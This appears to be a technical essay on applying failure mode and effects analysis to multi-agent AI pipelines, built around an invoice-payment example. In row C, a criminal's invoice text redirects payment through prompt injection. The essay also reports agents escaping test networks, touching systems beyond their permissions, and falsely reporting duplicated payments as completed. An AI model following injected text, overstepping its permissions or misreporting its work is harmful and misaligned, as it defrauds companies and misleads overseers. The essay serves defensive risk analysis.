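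The researchers define a failure mode as the mechanism by which a system can fail, which is closer to a cause in an FMEA worksheet. For example, "monoculture collapse" explains why a reviewer approves a wrong payment, but a team cannot score its severity until it knows what the agents got wrong.

### The four levels of AI-FMEA

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, offer something closer to a worksheet. Their AI-FMEA sorts failures into four levels:

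1. Technical components. The model, data, retrieval or supporting software fails, for example through a wrong prediction or a changed data format.
2. The operational loop. Each output may look plausible, but the agent picks the wrong tool, trusts outdated memory, skips a check, retries endlessly or asks for help too late.
3. Conduct. The agent does something it has no authority to do, or violates a requirement such as privacy or honesty.
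4. Network and governance. The connections between agents, or the way people supervise them, make the system unreliable.

One incident can involve all four levels. Pan and colleagues cite agents in cybersecurity tests that reached real systems. An agent finds a way out of the test network (level 1), keeps going when it should stop (level 2), and affects systems it has no permission to touch (level 3). The incident also reveals that nobody was supervising the test properly (level 4). The levels therefore describe different aspects of an incident, and a team that counts incidents by level will count some of them several times.

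The main table has twelve failure modes, each with its level or levels, typical causes, signals that could reveal it, and safeguards. Seven of them, slightly shortened, are:

| Failure mode | Level | Typical causes | Signals | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 1 | New users, sensors, policies or documents | More errors on fixed test cases | Monitoring for drift; targeted retesting |
| Unsound reasoning | 1–2 | Invented premises; ignored constraints | Repeated runs contradict each other; actions depart from the plan | Checks before action; handing over to a person |
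| Tool or environment failure | 1–2 | Timeouts; changed interfaces | More tool errors; longer trajectories | Health monitoring; automatic cutoff of a failing tool |
| Poisoned or outdated memory | 2 | Entries that never expire; unresolved contradictions | Old or unsupported statements keep returning | Filters on what enters memory; expiry of old entries |
| Unsafe action | 2–3 | Unclear instructions; excess permissions; mistaken target | Action outside the task's scope; attempts at destructive calls | Minimal permissions; independent approval; rollback |
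| Information loss between agents | 4 | Summaries; free-form messages | Quality falls with each handoff; critical facts missing | Structured messages; source excerpts; fewer handoffs |
| Failed containment of a test | 3–4 | Reduced safeguards; unintended network access | Traffic across the boundary | Lists of permitted destinations; automatic isolation |

The other five are sensitivity to small changes in the input, overconfidence, unsupported statements, harmful group behavior such as deadlock or collusion, and traps that an attacker sets in the agent's surroundings.

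The signals column is especially useful, since a team needs to know what would reveal a failure before it can choose a detection score. But the table has no effects column and no scores. Some of its failure modes would also be listed as causes on a worksheet. Drift is a change in the world since the developers tested the system, and a trap is something another person does, so both lead to harm only if the pipeline responds wrongly.

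### Lists from systems in use

MAST comes mostly from agents working on benchmark tasks, which have known answers. Three lists from 2026 draw on records of software that people were developing or using.

Paul and Nandy collected 150 incidents, 97 from the public records of open-source projects and 53 from companies. They sorted the failures into 23 modes by the component boundary where each one started, and reached a kappa of 0.84 after two rounds of settling disagreements. Retrieval accounted for 25.3% of the incidents, text generation for 20.7%, tools for 19.3%, orchestration (the software that directs the steps) for 18.7%, and mismatched data formats and similar integration problems for 16.0%. An outdated search index was the most common mode, at 10.7%. In 51% of incidents, the system kept producing wrong output while every health check passed. Staff took 4.2 days on average to discover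 such failures, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. The company incidents come from only a few organizations, and the collection excludes failures without a documented root cause.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed a single personal assistant for eight weeks and analyzed 22 failures that had set off no useful alarm. In one, a logging bug put an error page where the day's news should have been, and the model wrote a convincing report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. Wu first sorted the failures by the part of the system where they occurred, but gave this up because the same mechanism kept turning up in unrelated parts. The final list has five classes:

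- quirks of the computer the system runs on
- wrong design assumptions
- error messages that get lost on the way
- fabrication by the model
- omissions in operating the system, including faulty diagnostic tools

Wu also records a trigger, an amplifier that spread the failure and a "concealer" that kept people from noticing it. The concealer is a useful addition to FMEA because it explains a high detection score. But Wu and an AI collaborator classified all the failures, so nobody knows whether other people would classify them the same way.

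*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 faults from 40 open-source projects. Most were ordinary software faults. The largest category, with 72 faults, involved the software packages an agent needs and the environment it runs in. Of 145 practitioners who answered a survey, 83.8% said the list covered the faults they had met, though some said it lacked semantic failures and failures of coordination between agents. These gaps are understandable because the list comes from bug reports, and developers may never hear about a wrong answer that looks plausible.

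The three lists differ on which failures are common because they count different things: incidents with a known root cause, failures that raised no alarm, and bugs that developers fixed. They include little about the people who work with an agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes 12 failure modes of human–agent interaction. Microsoft also has its own taxonomy, which it has since revised.

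A team with records of its own pipeline can also make its own list of failure modes. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) presents a tool that builds such a list from a system's trajectories and sorts the failures by whether the remedy would go in the software around the agents, an agent's role, or an agent's knowledge of the subject. The paper rejects the idea that there is a true list to be discovered.

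The number of runs a team needs to read to find failure modes depends on how finely it classifies them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) divides 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 detailed labels. A random sample of 50 runs contained every category but only 81% of the labels, and 500 runs contained 95%. The labels that took longest to appear included misread tool output and poor sharing of information. Fifty runs can therefore give a team the outline of its FMEA worksheet, but the team still has to think of the rare failures itself, and a rare failure can be the most severe one.

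### One failure in six lists

Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and the technician accepts it and does the wrong work, although no component seems to have failed on its own. The six lists put this failure in quite different places.

| List | Closest entry | What the entry describes |
|---|---|---|
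| Cemri and colleagues (MAST) | No or incomplete verification | A missing safeguard |
| Reid and colleagues | Cascading reliability failure | The way the mistake spreads |
| Pan and colleagues (AI-FMEA) | Drift, because the documents changed; unsupported statement, because the model calls the procedure current | A cause and a failure mode |
| Paul and Nandy | Outdated search index | A cause |
| Wu | Omission in operation, if somebody forgot to remove the old version | A cause, and the reason nobody noticed |
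| Shah and colleagues | Missing validation of input data | A fault in the code |

MAST fits least well because it has no entry for retrieving the wrong document. A team that used only MAST would probably add a check to the end of the process and leave the old procedure in the index. Paul and Nandy's list would direct the team to the index, but it doesn't cover the technician. The lists are most useful as prompts, like the guide words in the ML FMEA. A team can go through several lists and ask at each step whether each entry could apply.

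### Keeping causes, modes and effects apart

Copying entries from these lists directly into the failure mode column would distort the worksheet by counting the same failure more than once. Suppose the assistant retrieves a superseded procedure for 8 of every 1,000 questions, and the technician follows it each time. A team that has read several lists might enter "outdated index", "no verification" and "wrong procedure carried out" as three failure modes. Each gets O = 7 on the TG-100 scale, so the worksheet would appear to show 24 failures per 1,000 questions instead of 8, and repairing the index would appear to solve three problems.

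Li and colleagues instruct their labeling model to avoid this kind of double counting. If the record shows a concrete defect, the model should report that defect and not also report a failure to test for it, which would be "the same failure described one level up". Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping separate lists of 34 fault types, 12 symptoms and 12 root causes. In one of their examples, the fault is a wrong model configuration, the symptom is an error when the agent contacts the model, and the root cause is an ambiguous setting.

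Whether something is a cause, a mode or an effect depends on the step under analysis. For the people who maintain the index, leaving an old procedure in it is a failure mode. For the retrieval step it is a cause, and the retrieval of the wrong procedure is in turn a cause of bad maintenance. The team therefore has to fix the step first and then ask what that step failed to do. For the maintenance assistant, this gives two rows:

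| Step | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the procedure | Returns a superseded version | Old version still in the index | Technician does the wrong work | Filter that admits only current versions |
| Write the answer | Calls a procedure current without support | Model receives no information about its status | Technician has no reason to doubt an old version | Answer template that takes the status from the document register |

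The technician needs a third row only if the company requires technicians to compare the version number with the register, because skipping that comparison is then a failure of a step. Otherwise the technician has done nothing wrong, and the chance that an experienced technician would recognize the old procedure belongs in the first row's detection score.

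## What does the analysis look like for one pipeline, step by step?

The invoice pipeline is small enough to analyze from start to finish. Suppose a company receives 5,000 invoices a month by email and handles them with three agents, a checker model, a person and a payment tool. The scores in this example are illustrative judgments, although published experiments with agents suggest how reasonable some of them are.

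### The process map

1. The extraction agent reads the invoice and records the supplier, invoice number, line items, total and bank account. A validation rule tests whether the line items add up to the total.
2. The matching agent finds the purchase order, either in its memory or in the purchasing system, and compares it with the invoice.
3. The approval agent prepares a payment.
4. The checker model compares the payment with the invoice and with the order that the matching agent passed on.
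5. A person approves any invoice above $10,000.
6. The payment tool submits the payment to the bank.

The bank sends the day's payments at 6 p.m. At 5 p.m., the accounting software lists any invoice number that has more than one payment, and each buyer gets a list of the payments from their own budget. Staff can still cancel a payment at that point. A failure is scored as undetected if nobody has stopped the payment by 6 p.m.

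The map should also show when each agent reads each document. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes a task in which an agent compares six invoices with purchase orders and goods receipts. In one version, somebody corrects a goods receipt during the task to account for rejected items, so an invoice no longer matches. An agent that read the receipt before the correction and relied on that copy would pay for goods the company had sent back.

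### The scales

The team uses the TG-100 percentages for occurrence (O) and detection (D). O measures the share of invoices with the failure, so O = 3 means two or three invoices a month, O = 4 means five, and O = 5 means up to ten. D measures the share of those failures that nobody stops in time. The team takes its existing safeguards into account, which Huq and colleagues did not do in their first round.

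The team writes its own severity scale. A late payment is a 2. Paying a genuine supplier the wrong amount is a 6, because the supplier will usually correct it, and paying a whole invoice twice is a 7. A large payment that nobody approved is an 8. Money sent to a criminal, which the company will probably never recover, is a 9.

### The worksheet

| Row | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Safeguards counted | S | O | D | RPN |
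|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Extraction agent records the wrong amount | Unusual number format | Supplier gets the wrong amount | Validation rule; order comparison; checker | 6 | 5 | 6 | 180 |
| B | Matching agent uses a superseded purchase order | Old order still in memory | Supplier gets the wrong amount | Checker | 6 | 4 | 7 | 168 |
| C | Extraction agent records a criminal's bank account | Text in the invoice redirects the payment | Money goes to the criminal | Checker | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
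| D | Payment tool pays an invoice twice | Tool times out and the agent retries | Supplier gets double the amount | List of double payments | 7 | 4 | 3 | 84 |
| E | Large bill skips human approval | Supplier splits the invoice to stay under the limit | Company makes a large payment that nobody approved | Buyers' lists | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |

A full worksheet would have many more rows.

### Reasons for the scores

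**Row A.** A German supplier may write €1,250 as 1.250, which the agent reads as 1.25. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) compared two extraction programs and found that one made most of its errors on varying field descriptions and number formats, while the other mostly failed arithmetic checks or missed line items. Those would be separate causes with their own rows.

The team guesses that the agent misreads up to ten amounts a month (O = 5) and should replace the guess with a measured rate when it has one. The safeguards can miss these errors. If the agent misreads the number format throughout an invoice, the line items still add up to the total, and if the supplier has delivered only part of the order, the order can't confirm the invoice amount. The team assumes that 5% of the errors get through (D = 6).

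**Row B.** Buyers revise about 100 orders a month, and the team guesses that the agent uses the old version for one in twenty of them. That makes five invoices a month (O = 4). The effect is the same as in row A, so the team gives it the same severity score, as AAPM's beginners' guide recommends. Detection is worse because the matching agent passes the old order to the checker, which then finds no mismatch. The team estimates that the checker misses 10% of these errors (D = 7).

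An agent that has both the old and the new order may still use the old one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested this with two small open models by replacing one unrelated statement in the model's input with an obsolete version of the fact in question. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for one model and to 87.8% for the other, although the current version was still in the input and the prompt explained that newer statements replace older ones. The obsolete facts often matched what the models had learned in training, which may have made them harder to ignore. But *STALE* (2026), a test with 400 scenarios, also found that a model can recognize a memory as outdated and still not act on the update. Adding the new order to the agent's memory is therefore a weak remedy. Keeping orders out of memory and making the agent fetch the current one each time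 would be safer.

**Row C.** A criminal posing as a supplier writes in the invoice that the bank details have changed and that the system should use the new account. The agent may follow this text as if it were an instruction from the company, an attack called prompt injection. The team expects ten such invoices a month and guesses that the agent follows the text in a quarter of them, so O = 3. The checker compares the payment with the same invoice, so the account numbers match, and it may also follow the text. The team assumes that the checker misses 15% (D = 8), which may be optimistic.

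**Row D.** A timeout means only that no reply arrived in time. The payment may have failed or gone through, or it may still be on its way. The team knows of about 25 timeouts a month and guesses that one in five leads to a second payment, which gives O = 4.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents make this mistake in a set of simulated services. When a request had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of cases, because they usually checked for the request before retrying. When the request was still on its way, they checked, found nothing, retried, and caused a duplicate in 56% of cases. The team's 20% is plausible for a mixture of the two cases, but the true figure depends on the bank's delays.

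The agent's own report doesn't help detect duplicates, since Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the cases with a duplicate. The detection score is as low as 3 entirely because of the accounting software's list of double payments, which the team expects to miss only one in 200.

**Row E.** A supplier bills an $18,000 job as two invoices of $9,000. Both match the purchase order, which allows part deliveries, and the checker processes only one payment at a time. An accounts clerk remembers two or three such cases a month, so O = 3. Only the buyers can catch this, by reading their daily lists, and the team assumes they overlook one case in five (D = 9). If the buyers don't read the lists, D is 10 and the RPN rises to 240.

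Four of the five detection scores are between 6 and 9. *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices* (Ranjith, 2026) gives a similar expected range for AI, 6 to 10, because AI failures are often silent.

### Checking that the scores make sense

The accounts manager can test the percentages by comparing the number of errors they imply with last year's complaints and losses. In row A, ten misread amounts a month, of which 5% get through, would mean about six wrong payments a year. Rows B and E also come to about six a year, row C to four or five, and row D to one every three years. If the company has lost money to a false bank account only once in five years, the scores in row C are probably too high.

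This test works only if everyone uses the same scale, because the same score can mean very different things on different scales. AWS's *Implementation guidelines for FMEA*, written for teams that run software on Amazon's cloud, base occurrence scores on how often a failure happens, with a 5 or 6 for a monthly failure and a 7 or 8 for a weekly one. Row B's five failures a month would get at least a 7 instead of a 4, raising its RPN from 168 to at least 294. A company with only 50 invoices a month would see the same failure less than once a year and give it a 1 or 2. The guidelines also advise teams to start with RPNs above 200, but that threshold makes sense only for scores from the guidelines' own scales.

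Detection scores can be just as misleading. On TG-100's scale, the 9 in row E means that staff catch about four splits out of five. On an older industrial scale, Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a 9 means that the chance of catching the failure is "very remote".

### Adding safeguards and rescoring

Rows C and E have the highest RPNs, and they would need attention anyway because their severities are 8 or higher. The team starts with C. The team also addresses row D, despite its low RPN, because the fix takes little work.

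For row C, the payment software now compares the payee's account with the account in a separate supplier record and blocks the payment if they differ. The agents cannot edit the record, and an employee changes it only after calling the supplier on a number the company already had. The extraction agent will still record the wrong account as often as before, so O stays at 3. The team lowers D from 8 to 3, so the RPN falls from 216 to 9 × 3 × 3 = 81.

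That is a large reduction to claim for one check. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* describes a more cautious way to rescore. Its team converted each detection score to a percentage and assumed that even a very effective check would still miss 20% of the failures that had gone undetected. For row C, this would reduce the 15% to 3%, which is closest to D = 5 and gives an RPN of 135. To justify D = 3, the new check has to stop 29 of every 30 redirected payments that would otherwise get through. A strict comparison in software could do that, but only if nobody can talk an employee into changing the supplier record. The pipeline's team should test this with fake requests before relying on the RPN of 81.

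The remedy for row D is a unique payment key, also called an idempotency key. The software attaches the key to each payment request, and the payment service carries out only one request with that key, however many arrive. In Li's experiments, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when every service accepted keys. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first request or changed it for the retry.

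The agent should therefore not choose the key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) found that one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called a second, invalid key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models always reused the valid key, but a company's payments shouldn't depend on such wording.

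The key also has to stay the same when a payment is retried. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes it from the agent, the action, its content and the time period. This could fail for payments, because a retry in the next time period would get a new key. The company instead uses the supplier number and the invoice number, which don't change. It must also make sure the payment service stores keys for long enough. If the service deletes them after a day, it would accept a later retry as a new payment.

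With these conditions met, the team lowers O in row D from 4 to 1, which means at most one double payment every two months before anyone looks at the list. The new RPN is 7 × 1 × 3 = 21. The key lowers the occurrence score because it prevents the second payment, while the account check lowers the detection score because it catches a mistake the agent has already made. The distinction isn't always obvious, but a team must not lower both scores for the same effect of one safeguard.

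Both safeguards can also block genuine payments, for example when a supplier really has changed banks or restarts its invoice numbers every January. The effect is usually a late payment, with a severity of 2, but each case needs a new row.

Row E now ranks highest with a score of 216, followed by A with 180, B with 168, C with 81 and D with 21. Neither safeguard affects row E, because the two halves of a split invoice have different numbers and go to the right account. The company could apply the $10,000 limit to the total billed against a purchase order, but it should test this on past invoices before lowering the score. Row C still needs attention despite its score of 81, because its severity remains 9.

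### Where the checker's mistakes belong

The worksheet does not need a sixth row for "checker approves a wrong amount", because row A's detection score already includes this mistake. On the team's figures, one wrong amount gets past the checker every two months. A separate row would give this O = 1 and, with nothing left to catch it, D = 10, for an RPN of 60. The worksheet would then show twelve wrong payments a year instead of six, the same double counting as in the maintenance example.

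Practitioners handle this differently. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis*, which concerns tests of radiotherapy machines, treats a fault in the machine as the failure mode, whereas earlier analyses used the failed test. In an online discussion among quality engineers, *Inspections Station Failures in PFMEA*, a moderator says an inspection step has two main failure modes, accepting a bad part and rejecting a good one. Another participant worries that adding rows for every inspection would make the worksheet cumbersome.

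Both of the moderator's failure modes can occur, but only rejecting correct work needs its own row in the invoice worksheet. If the checker rejects a correct invoice, the supplier is paid late, and no other row covers that. If it accepts a wrong invoice, the failure started in an earlier step and belongs in that step's row. The same rule applies to the person who approves large invoices.

### Who needs to be on the team

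The pipeline's developers could have written rows A and D, but probably not row E, which came from a clerk who knows how suppliers behave. Someone in purchasing estimated the 100 revised orders in row B.

People who do the work also know rules that nobody has written down. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can build an agent that flags faulty invoices. The task withholds the rule for which invoices to flag and every example of several kinds of fault, so the model has to get the rule from the customer. Written rules can also be out of date. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), an agent treats a $45,000 invoice as routine because its written procedure requires a procurement review only for larger sums, although the current limit is $25,000. The supplier's database entry also indicates that a review is necessary, but the procedure doesn't mention that entry and the agent ignores it.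 Because the agent followed its instructions, a developer reading the trajectory would miss the mistake that a procurement officer would see at once.

AWS's guidelines assign the analysis to a software team and have the product owner supply the business context. That may be enough for a database failure, but one person is unlikely to know the habits of accounts, purchasing and the suppliers. Ranjith recommends a standing team from several departments with a shared vocabulary, because these groups often use different terms.

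Such a team will often disagree about scores. Mississippi State University's guide suggests averaging scores that fall in adjacent categories. When the gap is wider, it requires the team to discuss the scores until everyone can accept the result. That discussion is sensible because a wide gap often means that people have different failures in mind. For example, a developer might give row E a 1 for occurrence because the approval agent never splits an invoice, while the clerk gives it a 5 because suppliers do. Averaging these to 3 would hide the fact that they were scoring different failures.

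### When to reopen the worksheet

The scores apply only to the pipeline that the team analyzed. Pan and colleagues advise companies to document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and to retest the parts it affects, because the earlier evidence may no longer be valid. For the invoice pipeline, a small change can affect several rows:

- **A new extraction model** reopens rows A and C. It also reopens the detection scores of both rows if the checker runs on the same model, since the two may share blind spots.
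- **A new prompt** can change how an agent behaves in steps that its author wasn't thinking about. An instruction to pay early and collect discounts might make the approval agent less willing to hold a doubtful invoice.
- **A new payment tool** reopens row D, even if it never times out. Some networks deliver the same request twice without any error, and Li found that this caused duplicates in 74% of cases for the strongest models. The company's key prevents this only if the new tool accepts it.
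- **A change in the company's business** can matter as much as a change in software. A hundred new suppliers in Germany would raise the occurrence score in row A, and a higher approval limit would let larger payments through without a person.

Repairs can also make earlier scores obsolete. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) planted errors in documents for an early-stage audit system whose stages did not yet work together properly. Their monitors could not distinguish the documents with planted errors from the clean ones, because the faulty connections hid the difference. A company whose pipeline is in that state may find few wrong amounts and give row A a low occurrence score. Once it repairs the connections, it should score the row again and expect to find more errors.

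Finally, the team should review a row's score when it doesn't match the team's records. Row A's O score of 5 is based on up to 10 misread amounts a month. If staff find 20 a month over a full quarter, the rate is 0.4%, O rises to 6, and row A's RPN becomes 216, the same as for the split invoices in row E.

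## Can the three scores be multiplied into a ranking?

With 20 misread amounts a month, row A would have the same RPN as split invoices (row E), and the same RPN that payments to a criminal's account (row C) had before the company added its account check. Ranking by RPN would give these failures equal priority, although the company usually only has to correct a misread amount but loses the whole payment in a theft.

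### Bowles's objections

Bowles (2003) made the standard criticism of the RPN in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization*, calling the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain his argument in detail in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*.

The scores are ranks, which show only order. On the invoice team's severity scale, a late payment is a 2 and money sent to a criminal is a 9. The team meant only that the theft is worse, but multiplying the scores treats it as four and a half times as bad. The team could also have given the theft a 10 without changing the order of its severities, and row C would then have led row E by 240 to 216.

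The possible products are unevenly spread. Only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as an RPN, and the only ones above 800 are 810, 900 and 1,000. The gap between two RPNs is therefore a poor measure of the difference in risk.

Many of these values cover very different failures. RPNs of 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 combinations of scores. Rows C and E both have an RPN of 216 because one has S = 9 and D = 8 while the other has S = 8 and D = 9.

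A one-point change in a score also affects the RPN much more in some rows than in others. Raising the severity by one point takes a row with S = 3, O = 8 and D = 8 from 192 to 256, but takes a row with S = 8, O = 3 and D = 8 from 192 to only 216. Teams are rarely sure of a score to within a point, so this affects real rankings. If the clerk has undercounted and there are five split invoices a month, row E's occurrence score should be 4 instead of 3, which raises its RPN by 72. The same one-point error in row D would change its RPN by only 21.

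Bowles's last objection is that nobody can compare RPNs without knowing what a point on one scale is worth on another. Reducing severity from 8 to 4 halves the RPN, and so does reducing the detection score from 8 to 4. Whether the two improvements are equally valuable depends on what the failures cost, which the RPN doesn't include.

### Converting the ranks back to probabilities

The percentages on the TG-100 scale let us see how large the errors can be. Multiplying the failure rate by the share of failures that go unnoticed gives the rate of undetected failures. The table shows this calculation for three rows, assuming they have the same severity.

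| O | D | O × D | Failure rate | Share missed | Undetected failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 5% | 0.2% | 100 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.2% | 1% | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.2% | 2% | 40 |

The top two rows have the same RPN, but one lets through at least five times as many failures as the other. The difference could be larger because O = 10 covers every rate above 5%. If the step fails 60% of the time, the difference is sixtyfold. The bottom row is more worrying because it has a higher RPN than the top row but less than half as many undetected failures, so a team that worked in order of RPN would start with the smaller problem.

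Multiplying the scores goes wrong because each extra point of O roughly doubles the failure rate, so O behaves like the logarithm of that rate. Multiplying two probabilities corresponds to adding their logarithms. Adding O and D gives 12, 9 and 10 for the three rows, which is the right order. The D scale is too uneven for addition to work reliably, but a team that knows the percentages can multiply those instead.

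Some teams have percentages but still convert them to ranks. *Determining the quality control frequency of an MR‐linac* calculates failure rates and the probability of missing a failure for tests of a radiotherapy machine, then converts them to TG-100 scores. On that scale, 0.6% and 1% both become O = 7, so the conversion discards the difference between them.

### The RPN as a way to start a discussion

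Defenders of the RPN can reply that it only needs to start a discussion. AAPM's beginners' guide says that a perfect score does not exist and that teams often sort their tables by severity as well as by RPN. The US car industry's standards group, AIAG (2008), suggested that companies not use the RPN as their main way to assess risk.

This is a reasonable defense for a team that will discuss every row. It works less well when people use the number to decide whether anybody has to act. Barsalou (2022) notes in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* that some customers require their suppliers to reduce every RPN above a threshold, a practice he thinks they should avoid. Such a supplier can get below the threshold by changing a doubtful 5 to a 4, without improving anything.

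### Action priority

AIAG wrote the 2019 handbook jointly with the German car industry's association. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a summary from the German association's quality center, lists the replacement of the RPN by action priority among the main changes. Barsalou condenses the handbook's lookup table into a matrix, which looks like this when rearranged by severity:

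| O | S = 1 | S = 2–3 | S = 4–6 | S = 7–8 | S = 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | Low | Low; medium if D ≥ 5 | Medium; high if D ≥ 5 | High | High |
| 6–7 | Low | Low | Low; medium if D ≥ 2 | High | High |
| 4–5 | Low | Low | Low; medium if D ≥ 7 | Medium; high if D ≥ 7 | Medium; high if D ≥ 2 |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Low | Low; medium if D ≥ 5 | Low; medium if D is 5 or 6; high if D ≥ 7 |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

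Severity has the most influence on the priority, followed by occurrence and then detection. A failure with S = 10, O = 5 and D = 2 has high priority, while one with S = 5, O = 2 and D = 10 has low priority, although both have an RPN of 100. For a high priority, the team has to act or document a strong reason why the existing safeguards are enough. For a medium priority it should do one or the other, and for a low priority it may do neither. The handbook describes these as priorities for action, not levels of risk.

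To test whether the table reduces work, Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores, with every score equally common. An RPN threshold of 100 would have required action on 5,141 of them. The table rated 3,199 as high, and about 5,250 as high or medium. A company therefore saves work only if it takes no action on medium priorities. Scores are not equally common in real worksheets, so a company's own figures could be quite different.

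The table avoids multiplying ranks, but it depends on its scales, which the handbook revised at the same time. The table always gives failures with O = 1 low priority, which makes sense if a low occurrence score means the failure practically cannot happen, as it may on the scales that Barsalou describes. But on the TG-100 scale, O = 1 allows the invoice company one failure every two months. If the company sent money to a criminal that often and had no check (S = 9, O = 1, D = 10), the table would still give the failure low priority.

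In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026) combined the table with TG-100 scores in this way. Nine physicists from different cancer centers in Ontario scored 63 failure modes. The researchers then compared the failures that the table rated high or medium with those that TG-100's rule selects, which are the top quarter by RPN plus any failure with a severity of 8 or more. For the main comparison, they used each failure's lowest occurrence score, highest severity score and average detection score.

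The table selected 7 failures and the TG-100 rule selected 30, including the same 7. The table left out 11 of the 12 failures with a severity of 9, including a collision between the machine and a patient. Rangel and colleagues see the shorter list as an advantage, partly because some of the omitted failures are very unlikely and easy to notice. Using the table also took less than half the time. When a team adds failures to the worksheet, the top quarter changes but the table's boundaries stay fixed.

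In their counts, the table appears more sensitive than the TG-100 rule to differences between scorers, although they suggest it is less sensitive. The table selected 8 failures with average scores and 38 with the worst score anyone had given, while the TG-100 rule selected 24 and 30. A hospital that adopts the table should probably keep the separate rule for severe failures.

### What the SAE standards now allow

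SAE International (2021) added action priority to J1739, its FMEA standard for vehicles, and Barsalou notes that teams may use either action priority or the RPN. The current edition, SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), is marked "stabilized" and was last revised in January 2021, so teams still have that choice. A company that wants to deviate from the standard's requirements needs to document its reasons and get its customer's agreement.

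SAE International's newer general standard, SAE1025, also includes quantitative criticality analysis, which determines risk from calculated or estimated failure rates instead of ranks.

### The military criticality number

That approach is much older than action priority. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), known as MIL-STD-1629A, gives this formula for the criticality number of a failure mode:

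*C*ₘ = β × α × λₚ × *t*

- λₚ is the failure rate of the part, for example per hour.
- α is the fraction of the part's failures that take this form. The fractions for all of a part's failure modes add up to 1.
- β is the probability that the failure mode, once it occurs, leads to an effect of the stated severity. It is 1 for an actual loss, between 0.1 and 1 for a probable loss, above 0 and up to 0.1 for a possible loss, and 0 for no effect.
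- *t* is the operating time in hours, or the number of operating cycles.

Suppose a relay fails twice in a million hours, 55% of its failures are failures to trip, and half of those cause the mission to be lost. For a 1,000-hour mission, *C*ₘ = 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.000002 × 1,000 = 0.00055. About 5 or 6 missions in 10,000 would be lost this way.

Adding up the criticality numbers of a part's failure modes within one severity category gives *C*ᵣ, the number of system failures of that severity to expect from the part. Severity sorts the failures into four categories, from catastrophic to minor, and is never multiplied. The numbers are comparable within each category. When no failure rates are available, the standard uses five probability levels, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely".

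MIL-STD-1629A excludes software, but its arithmetic also works for the invoice pipeline. In row A, the extraction agent misreads the amount on 0.2% of invoices (α × λₚ), 5% of those errors lead to a wrong payment (β), and the company handles 5,000 invoices a month (*t*). Multiplying these gives half a wrong payment a month on average. Here β replaces the detection score, using a probability instead of a rank. The calculation assumes that a team can estimate a language model's failure rate, which is much harder than looking up a relay's failure rate in a catalog.

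### Expected loss

Multiplying the number of undetected failures by what each one costs gives the expected loss:

expected loss per year = invoices per year × failure rate × share missed × cost per failure

Every factor is a real quantity, so the product has a meaning. The costs below are assumptions for the example.

- The average invoice is for $4,000, and the company never recovers money sent to a criminal.
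- A wrong amount costs $300 on average, in staff time and overpayments that suppliers keep.
- Suppliers return nine out of ten double payments, so each double payment costs $400 on average.
- Split bills add up to $18,000, and the company would have refused to pay one in twenty of them. The average cost is therefore $900.

The failure rates are the team's estimates from before it added any new safeguards.

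| Row | Failure | RPN | Action priority | Undetected per year | Cost of each | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Criminal's bank account | 216 | High | 4.5 | $4,000 | $18,000 |
| E | Split invoice skips approval | 216 | Medium | 6 | $900 | $5,400 |
| A | Misread amount | 180 | Low | 6 | $300 | $1,800 |
| B | Superseded purchase order | 168 | Medium | 6 | $300 | $1,800 |
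| D | Double payment | 84 | Medium | 0.3 | $400 | $120 |

Rows C and E have the same RPN, but the expected loss for row C is more than three times that for row E. Expected loss is equal for rows A and B, even though their RPNs differ.

Action priority also puts row C first, but it rates row A below row D, although misread amounts cost fifteen times as much as double payments. It also rates A below B, although the two have the same severity and the same rate of undetected failures, and A happens twice as often as B. The table is supposed to give occurrence more weight than detection, but A ranks lower because occurrence scores of 4 and 5 fall into the same band, while detection scores of 6 and 7 fall into different bands.

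The dollar figures are only as accurate as the guesses behind them, but the formula makes it easy to find which guesses could change the ranking. Row C stays ahead of row E as long as the agent follows a criminal's text in at least 7.5% of cases, and the assumed rate is 25%. Row E would catch up with row C if the company should have refused one in six split bills, rather than the assumed one in twenty. Somebody in purchasing could check that rate by reviewing last year's split bills.

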